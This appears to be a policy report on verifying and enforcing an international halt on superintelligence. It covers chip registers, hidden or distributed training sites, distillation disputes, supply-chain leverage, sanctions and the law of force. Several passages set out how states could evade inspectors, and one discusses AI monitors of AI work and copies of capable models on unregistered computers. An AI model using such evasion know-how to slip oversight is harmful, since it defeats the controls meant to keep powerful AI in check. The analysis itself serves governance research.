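Governments could trace many of the rest by demanding sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, together they would have more computing power than the New Carlisle site. They are probably scattered among many owners, most with nothing to hide, but inspectors could not assume so. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a carefully concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

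Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where the chip is. A company could truthfully report that it owned 50,000 chips but lie about what was in one of its buildings. A coalition would need a full count of chips when it began, with penalties for false declarations and perhaps an amnesty for chips that owners declared late. If the factory register then worked, the coalition wouldn't have to repeat the count on that scale.

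### Training spread over many sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could get around existing and proposed limits by spreading training over many small sites, though at greater cost, and that technical countermeasures alone would not stop them.

Splitting a project among more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall imagines a secret American project of 10²⁶ FLOP divided among 131 small sites, each on the premises of a larger electricity user. About 235,000 places could hide such a site, so a random visit would have a one in 1,800 chance of finding one. But 2,649 visits a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within two years. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, more than ten times as many.

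The same method is worst at catching small violations. For a project a tenth as large, with thirteen sites, inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year. MIRI's ceiling is a tenth of that project's size, so a project just over it might need only one or two sites, which random visits would seldom find. Parshall also assumes that inspectors always recognise what they find, that the electricity data have not been falsified, and that nobody generates their own power. Those assumptions suit a government policing its own companies, but the method would not help the United States check on a secret Chinese government project unless China opened its power records and someone independent could test them.

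Rahman thinks chip registers, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such projects detectable again. This is plausible for a private company, which would have to keep its technicians, electricians and landlords quiet. But a government could staff a project with soldiers, house it on military bases and threaten anyone who talked.

### When less computing power is enough

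MIRI's draft restricts research because better algorithms would otherwise weaken its limit on computing power. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when an agreement begins, sixteen times MIRI's ceiling. If that amount halves every year, it would fall to the ceiling in four years. A developer with 10,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could complete the original amount in about nineteen days.

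| Years after the agreement begins | FLOP needed | Compared with a ceiling of 10²⁴ | H100s needed to finish in nineteen days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 16 times | 10,000 |
| 1 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 times | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times | 2,500 |
| 4 | 10²⁴ | Equal | 625 |
| 7 | 1.25 × 10²³ | One eighth | 78 |

After four years, a developer could reach the capability without exceeding the ceiling, although MIRI's rules would still require inspectors to approve the run. A secret project would also be much smaller by then. Satellite images would probably reveal an early project, but after seven years a project's chips would fit in a shipping container.

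The coalition could keep its original margin by halving the ceiling every year, to 6.25 × 10²² FLOP after four years. The rules would then cover many more laboratories and companies, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before factory tracking or inspection does, because hidden sites become harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings as the ceiling falls.

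The margin of sixteen would last about two and a half years if the computing power needed fell by two-thirds each year, the estimate on which MIRI bases its case for those restrictions. After consulting the people who drafted MIRI's agreement, Rahman assumes that the restrictions would slow the improvement in efficiency to 50 per cent a year, which would make the margin last nearly seven years. In this example, the restrictions would therefore add more than four years if inspectors could enforce them.

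A higher ceiling would be easier to police at first. Some proposals set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Parshall calculates that a single secret site would need about 20,000 H100s to reach that level in two years and would draw about 32 MW, well within what satellite images can reveal. But a higher ceiling permits much more powerful AI from the start.

### AI that does AI research

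The restrictions on research are harder to check than the limit on training. Scher cites an analysis of the ideas used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such small groups of chips. However, researchers would need more chips to confirm some of the most important ideas, which show their value only in large experiments.

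Researchers are easier to monitor than their ideas. The few with the right skills often have a public record, and inspectors could interview them, station auditors at their employers and use AI to check their code for forbidden methods. Scher lists 28 such measures, including lie detectors and undercover stings, many of which would be deeply unpleasant to live under. Scher guesses that outlawing the research would by itself reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. Such a law would do a lot to deter companies but would hardly hinder a government that ordered the work itself.

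Automation weakens this approach by removing the people. A government could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, none of which would need a salary, talk to a journalist or defect. Smaller versions might run on ordinary computers. At OpenAI, the value of the coding agents that researchers use has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This suggests how quickly the work could change, though it doesn't measure how much research those agents do alone.

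AI could also help inspectors. AI systems have no right to privacy, so a coalition could record everything they did in registered data centres and search the records for forbidden research. An AI could read a company's code and report only violations, so that foreign inspectors never saw the company's secrets. Both governments would first have to trust that AI. These methods would miss any capable model that someone had already copied to an unregistered computer, so the coalition would have to secure capable models before relying on such monitoring.

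### Distillation and the September accusations

Developers can save computing power by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A limit on training covers the computing power used to train the new model but not the far larger amount used to train the stronger one. A company could therefore keep to the limit and still produce a better model than inspectors expected.

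On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since 2024. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to its use to copy restricted abilities.

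China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished the companies, but said China was still willing to discuss AI risks. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

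Two months later, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) described a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. The review found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the chips they could not buy. This is evidence that the practice is widespread, but not that it is illegal or that it explains most of China's progress. The researchers who wrote those papers had little reason to hide the work. If a treaty banned it, they would stop publishing and investigators would lose this evidence.

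Distillation threatens a coalition's limits on who may have powerful AI more than it threatens a worldwide halt. A student model learns mostly what its teacher can already do, so if nobody trained stronger teachers, distillation would spread existing abilities without adding much to them. Developers can also watch for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that companies relying on distillation would struggle as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These defences don't work for models that anyone can download. Inspectors could instead test new models and investigate any that were much more capable than their declared training should allow.

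The two governments broadly agree on what distillation is, but they have no shared rule for when it becomes cheating and no body that both would trust to examine the evidence. A superintelligence agreement without such a body would lead to the same dispute over every suspected violation, with far more at stake.

### Whether to begin or build first

MIRI and RAND researchers disagree about how much of this verification technology must exist before governments sign an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that its plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025. Inspectors would start with constant physical access to the chips and use on-chip mechanisms only later. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think states could eventually build six largely independent layers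 of verification, but that cheats could probably get round the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

The groups disagree partly because they have different rules in mind. Baker and colleagues want governments to be able to check how a data centre uses thousands of chips while its owner keeps its models and data secret. For example, inspectors might have to confirm, without seeing a model, that a company had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. MIRI would accept much more intrusion and would switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Confirming that a building has no power is far easier than confirming that a billion calculations served a permitted purpose. A strict halt may therefore be easier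 to verify than a moderate set of safety rules, although governments will find a halt much harder to accept.

Some critics doubt that waiting for better tools would help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the argument of Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would mean controlling computers everywhere. The paper adds that large projects could become hard to detect within a decade if training keeps spreading to smaller sites. This is a serious objection to a halt that might last several decades, but also a reason to start one while large projects still need large buildings.

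The longer governments wait, the more computing capacity they will have to search. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, so MIRI's plan would already require a much larger search than when its team called it sufficient. Governments could count chips, protect whistleblowers and begin interviews now, while engineers develop the devices. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect such low-tech methods to be critical if governments need verification soon.

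These methods could deter cheating without catching every violation. In the earlier example of two rivals, inspectors needed to stop about 64 per cent of violations to deter the more confident state. Three methods that each had an even chance of exposing a project would together catch it about 88 per cent of the time, if they failed independently. In practice they often wouldn't fail independently, because putting a project on a guarded military base makes it harder for inspectors, spies and informants alike to expose it. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A coalition could probably police companies with the methods available now, but the United States and China would take a larger risk by relying on them to check each other.

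## Could a coalition stop a state that refuses?

Whether a coalition can stop a forbidden project once it has been found depends on who is building it and who objects. If the United States and China both want to stop a smaller state, they have the means, but they may not act together. Middle powers that want to stop the United States or China need to withhold something the target can't do without, and then withstand its response.

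### The major powers against a smaller state

A rich country outside the agreement that kept training bigger models would soon have trouble getting more chips. Nvidia alone supplies about 86 per cent of the world's AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). If China also refused to sell its own chips, the country could try to make replacements secretly, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

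A state that refused might manage for a while with the chips it already had. With 10,000 H100s, it could pass MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. The United States and China would therefore have to go beyond a chip embargo by imposing sanctions and freezing the state's assets. If these measures failed, MIRI would allow narrow attacks on its AI facilities. But few countries could hold out for long against both American and Chinese sanctions. North Korea has survived American sanctions largely because China kept trading with it.

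That example also shows how the arrangement could fail. The United States would have to punish Israel as readily as China punished Pakistan, and each would suspect the other of being lenient with a friendly state. A major power might even let a friendly state do research that it had promised not to do itself. Some possible holdouts, including Israel and Pakistan, also have nuclear weapons, so force could be too dangerous even for the two strongest states acting together.

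### What middle powers could withhold

Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and one missing input can halt production, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Many of those inputs come from middle powers. Akimitsu points out that raising the price of a small input achieves almost nothing. If a chemical makes up 1 per cent of a chip's cost, tripling its price raises the chip's cost by only 2 per cent, so a supplier has to refuse to sell to have much effect.

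The shares below are as of July 2026 and come mostly from Akimitsu. The timings are rough estimates, because companies rarely publish their inventories.

| What they could withhold | Who holds it | When it would hurt | What would soften it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | Netherlands: 100% | Years, or months if repairs also stopped | Machines already installed |
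| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Largely Japan; five firms make 90% of wafers | Weeks to months | Factory stocks, other suppliers |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea: about 79% | Months | Stocks, the American firm Micron |
| Advanced chips and their packaging | Taiwan: 90% of packaging, about 92% of chip-making on 2021 research | Weeks to months | Chips already installed, factories in America |
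| Access to customers | EU, Japan, Britain and others | Months | Customers at home, government money |
| Data-centre sites | Host countries | Hours, at those sites | Data centres at home |
| Finance | Gulf states, Norway, Japan and others | A year or more | Companies' own income |
| Researchers | Many countries | Years | Existing staff, AI that does research |

The South Korean figure follows from Akimitsu's measure of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory, and the largest, SK Hynix, has about 57 per cent of the market. The total of 4,174 fits shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent, with Samsung second and Micron third. Because Micron is American, the United States would keep a supplier of its own, although Micron also has large plants in Japan and Taiwan.

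Figures for Japan are harder to find. The Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major wafer makers, and others are important in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to transfer a circuit's pattern to the wafer. *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war*, an anonymous compilation posted by pq-cybarg and a weak source, puts Japan's share of high-end photoresist at about 75 per cent.

A company's nationality also doesn't show where it does its work. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, only one of which involves work done in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, but four involve work done in Vietnam. A government can more easily stop a factory at home than one its companies own abroad, but it isn't guaranteed control over either.

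These levers are also less independent than they look in a table. Japan sends wafers and chemicals to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and South Korea sends much of its memory to Taiwan, where TSMC packages it with the processors. If Japan stopped its exports, it would hurt other members of the coalition before it hurt an American AI company. The Netherlands could instead sell machines to TSMC on the condition that TSMC refuse to supply forbidden projects, but Taiwan would still lose those customers.

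So most of the pressure on the United States would have to go through Taiwan, which is probably the least able to apply it. China claims the island, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it has no seat at the United Nations. It could not easily join an ordinary treaty, and Beijing would object to making it a full member. Taiwan also depends on American protection, so it would be reluctant to stop selling the United States its most valuable product.

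The coalition's other options are weaker. Brookings notes that large American technology companies have changed their behaviour to keep access to the European market, but those changes concerned how they ran their products. A company that expected to build superintelligence might give up European sales for a few years instead. Investors in middle powers could sell their shares in AI companies, but the buyers would pay for the shares, not the companies, so the companies would lose little unless they needed to raise more money.

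Host governments can act fastest, by cutting the power to data centres in their countries. This would immediately interrupt a company's foreign business but leave its largest American sites running. A reader of Forethought's plan suggested taking over Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, which are registered in Britain. The British government could seize their offices and computers, but it could hardly force the researchers to keep working or stop them from moving to California.

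### How long a cut-off would take to work

ASML expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, over 45 per cent more than in 2025, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of the company's results call. If it stopped shipping them for a year, chip-makers would go without those new machines but could keep using the ones they already have. Withholding repairs and spare parts would hurt them sooner. pq-cybarg repeats unconfirmed reports that ASML could even disable TSMC's machines remotely, but that would also cut off the coalition's own members from TSMC's chips.

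Refusing to sell finished chips would work faster than refusing to sell machines, but it would take nothing away from data centres already running. World AI computing capacity has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. MIRI uses an estimate that better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. Together, these gains let a developer do about 7.8 times as much every year (2.6 × 3). A complete cut-off would stop the growth in chips but not the threefold yearly gain from better methods.

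| How much more effective computing power a project needs | Time with new chips | Time without new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 times | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |

On these assumptions, a perfect embargo would nearly double the time to superintelligence, and it would add the most time if the coalition acted early. The real delay could be longer, because chips break and researchers need computing power to test new methods. It could also be shorter, because TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, Intel has its own advanced factories, and the American government would spend heavily to expand both.

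China has been under a partial chip embargo for years. The United States began restricting its access to advanced chips in 2022, and ASML is not allowed to sell it EUV machines. Still, MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. But the embargo had large gaps. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) describes new evidence of extensive smuggling through Singapore, and Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries until the United States moved to stop them in November. So China's progress is only moderate evidence that a tighter embargo would fail.

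Existing export controls leave middle powers with less to threaten China with. China was never allowed to buy the Netherlands' most advanced chipmaking machines, so the Dutch government cannot threaten to cut them off. It could still withhold older equipment and repairs to machines already in China, but it is resisting American demands to do so.

### What the United States and China could do in return

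The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, shows how Washington might treat a reluctant ally. It would require the Dutch company ASML, under threat of American sanctions, to stop selling new chip-making machines to China and servicing the ones already there. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill, citing Dutch sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). At the time, Reiners expected Congress to add the bill to the annual defence bill, though the White House could choose not to enforce its toughest parts.

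The United States bases such demands on its claim to control some goods made abroad with American technology. ASML is especially exposed because it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and an American ban on exporting those light sources would stop its EUV production. But this power works much better for preventing sales than for forcing them. If the Dutch government banned sales to the United States, Washington could punish ASML, but cutting off its parts would leave America with fewer machines.

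Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, mentions a more drastic possibility from a thought experiment by European researchers. In it, the Pentagon comes to see losing control of ASML's machines as a threat comparable to nuclear proliferation, and Washington demands a share in running the company. An administration that believed superintelligence would decide the world's future might well try this.

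Brookings expects the United States to react even to a group of middle powers that only wanted more AI of its own. Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, restrict what customers do with American cloud services, or put tariffs on semiconductors under Section 232, a law that lets the president limit imports for national security. It could also discourage governments from taking part by casting doubt on its defence commitments, which would be harder for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to bear than any tariff.

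Countries could lose access to American AI very quickly. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models came less than two weeks after the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy (2026) reports in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the government also temporarily stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. Both restrictions ended, but a hospital or ministry that relied on such a model would have had little time to replace it. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) identifies another source of American leverage in the Cloud Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

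China's strongest reply would be to withhold minerals. Akimitsu puts China's share of the world's gallium, which chip-makers use, at 99 per cent and its share of rare-earth processing at 90 per cent. When China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, prices outside China rose sharply, but American AI companies kept expanding, which suggests that even a near-monopoly may not stop a rich buyer. Other countries could refine their own gallium, because it occurs widely and China's advantage comes from its factories. But building the plants would take time, and Reiners warns that Beijing might punish the Netherlands before then as a warning to others.

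For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations over export controls and concluded that ASML by itself gives the Netherlands little leverage. The Dutch case is a useful test because no company has a more complete monopoly than ASML. The finding also supports the middle-power plan's proposal to act in unison, because Washington could find a new supplier of some chemicals but would struggle to replace Dutch machines, Japanese materials, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories all at once.

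### Who has signed, and who holds the supply chain

The two declarations of 2026 show which governments are willing to be named together on the dangers of AI, though they include no request to withhold anything. Press releases list different states for the Paris declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine, including Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, which were not among the first six reported. The list for the September declaration is the one the President of the Republic of Finland published at the launch.

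| | Main role in the supply chain | September Call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Materials and equipment | No | Yes |
| Germany | Mirrors for lithography machines | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Memory | No | No |
| Taiwan | Advanced chips and packaging | No | No |
| United States | Chip design, software and other machines | No | No |
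| China | Refined minerals | No | No |

Japan's signature in Paris matters because Japan supplies materials that chip factories use every day. South Korea and Taiwan are the most important states that did not sign. Without them, the signatories could slow the building of new factories but could not directly stop the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan's absence may reveal little about its views, since other governments often leave it out of diplomatic statements, but that does not explain South Korea's absence.

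Several of these governments also belong to Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Japan, South Korea and the EU are members, and the Netherlands joined in June (Martindale 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*). Members can still disagree with Washington, as the Dutch have done, but membership gives the United States regular contact with the officials whose help a coalition would need, and a chance to object early.

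Britain is the country most likely to recruit other states to a coalition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain leads the G20, which includes the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. But his government has rejected a ban on superintelligence at home, so any agreement he proposes will probably cover testing and safety standards.

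### When the law allows force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. The Charter allows two main exceptions. Under Articles 39 to 42, the Security Council can decide that something threatens international peace, call for temporary measures, order sanctions and, if sanctions are not enough, authorise military action. Under Article 51, states may defend themselves, alone or together, if an armed attack occurs.

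The UN Security Council could impose sanctions on a small state that refuses. If the United States and China agreed, they would need seven more votes from the other thirteen members and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. The sanctions would then bind every UN member. The Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, because each can veto measures aimed at itself. Middle powers could still stop selling chips to either country without the Council's permission, subject to their trade agreements, but they could not use the Council to make other states do the same.

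The coalition would have to justify an attack as self-defence. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. Under the standard they use, which dates from the 1840s, the need to strike must be immediate and leave no other choice. Training an AI system does not fit that standard well. The builder may not intend to attack anyone, the system may not work, and the same data centre may serve hospitals and banks.

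In the closest precedent, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared the reactor would be used to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Some lawyers would allow a state to strike when it has its last chance to defend itself, even if the attack it fears is further off. This fits the fear of superintelligence better, since a state that waited might be unable to defend itself. But nobody knows when that last chance would be, and a rule that let each government decide would permit many wars.

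The middle-power plan would treat the most dangerous AI research as an armed attack, but Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties, so the plan could not make force lawful where the Charter forbids it. A government that expected extinction would probably act anyway, but it would find fewer allies, and the target would have a stronger case for retaliating.

### The risk of nuclear war

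The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either could mistake a limited strike on a data centre for the start of a larger war, particularly if the strike also disrupted military communications. Its leaders would be under pressure to respond before they knew the facts. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons and some rely on American ones for protection. If those states attacked the United States, they would be attacking their protector, and if they attacked China, they would need the United States to protect them from retaliation.

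A successful attack might only delay the project, so the coalition might have to repeat it. If each attack carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, four would carry about 19 per cent. For a government that put the chance of superintelligence causing extinction at 10 per cent, attacking would be the worse risk even if it removed that danger completely, unless the government considered extinction at least about twice as bad as nuclear war. At MIRI's much higher estimates, not attacking would be the worse risk. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why two governments with the same intelligence reports could disagree about whether to attack.

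Even without a coalition, the major powers could start such a war through sabotage or the preventive conflict that *Demonstrating Restraint* warns about. Middle powers might reasonably argue that early economic pressure is safer than leaving the major powers to frighten each other.

### Would threats restrain the race or speed it up?

The strongest argument for pressure is that the threat alone might be enough. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological chokepoints* advises governments to preserve their leverage within allied coalitions and use it as a deterrent rather than a routine weapon. AI companies plan data centres years ahead and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them. If investors saw a serious risk that the chips would not arrive, they might demand limits long before anyone stopped a shipment.

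The threat may also be strongest when AI is most dangerous. Winter-Levy finds that a place in the supply chain is most valuable to middle powers if progress is fast and only the leaders, with their enormous computing power, can build the best systems. Coalition supporters fear much the same future. Winter-Levy is discussing how middle powers could secure access to AI, but governments could use the same position to ask for a halt.

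In the earlier example of two equal rivals, a state that put the danger at 10 per cent gained 35 by racing while its rival held back. If that state saw an even chance that the coalition would act, a threatened loss of more than 70 would outweigh the gain. To make it hold back even while its rival raced, the threatened loss would have to exceed 90. A coalition could therefore use a smaller threat if it pressed both major powers at once and each believed the other would give in. Middle powers are better placed to do this than Washington or Beijing, whose demands look like attempts to win the race.

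The strongest argument against pressure is that a threatened state will speed up its AI development. Farrell describes a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind, "leaving everyone less safe". A public threat to cut off chips would give Washington a reason to stockpile them, build factories and start its largest training runs sooner. China's effort to replace American chips suggests that large states respond this way. The supply chain would then become less concentrated, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should keep it concentrated because concentration makes new chips easier to track.

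Japan in 1941 is the most worrying historical example. It depended on the United States for most of its oil, and after an American embargo that summer it had reserves for perhaps two years. Its leaders chose to attack before the reserves ran down. The embargo wasn't their only reason, since they were already fighting a war in China and had other reasons for expanding it. But it gave them a deadline, and a chip embargo would do the same to a government that believed it was two years from superintelligence.

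The target's response will depend partly on what it can keep by complying. A coalition could keep supplying chips for medicine, business and existing AI to any country that accepted inspections, and could promise to restore supplies quickly to any that stopped a forbidden project. By refusing, the United States would then be risking its ordinary AI industry for the sake of superintelligence. If members demanded surrender and offered nothing in return, Americans who wanted to race would find it much easier to win the argument.
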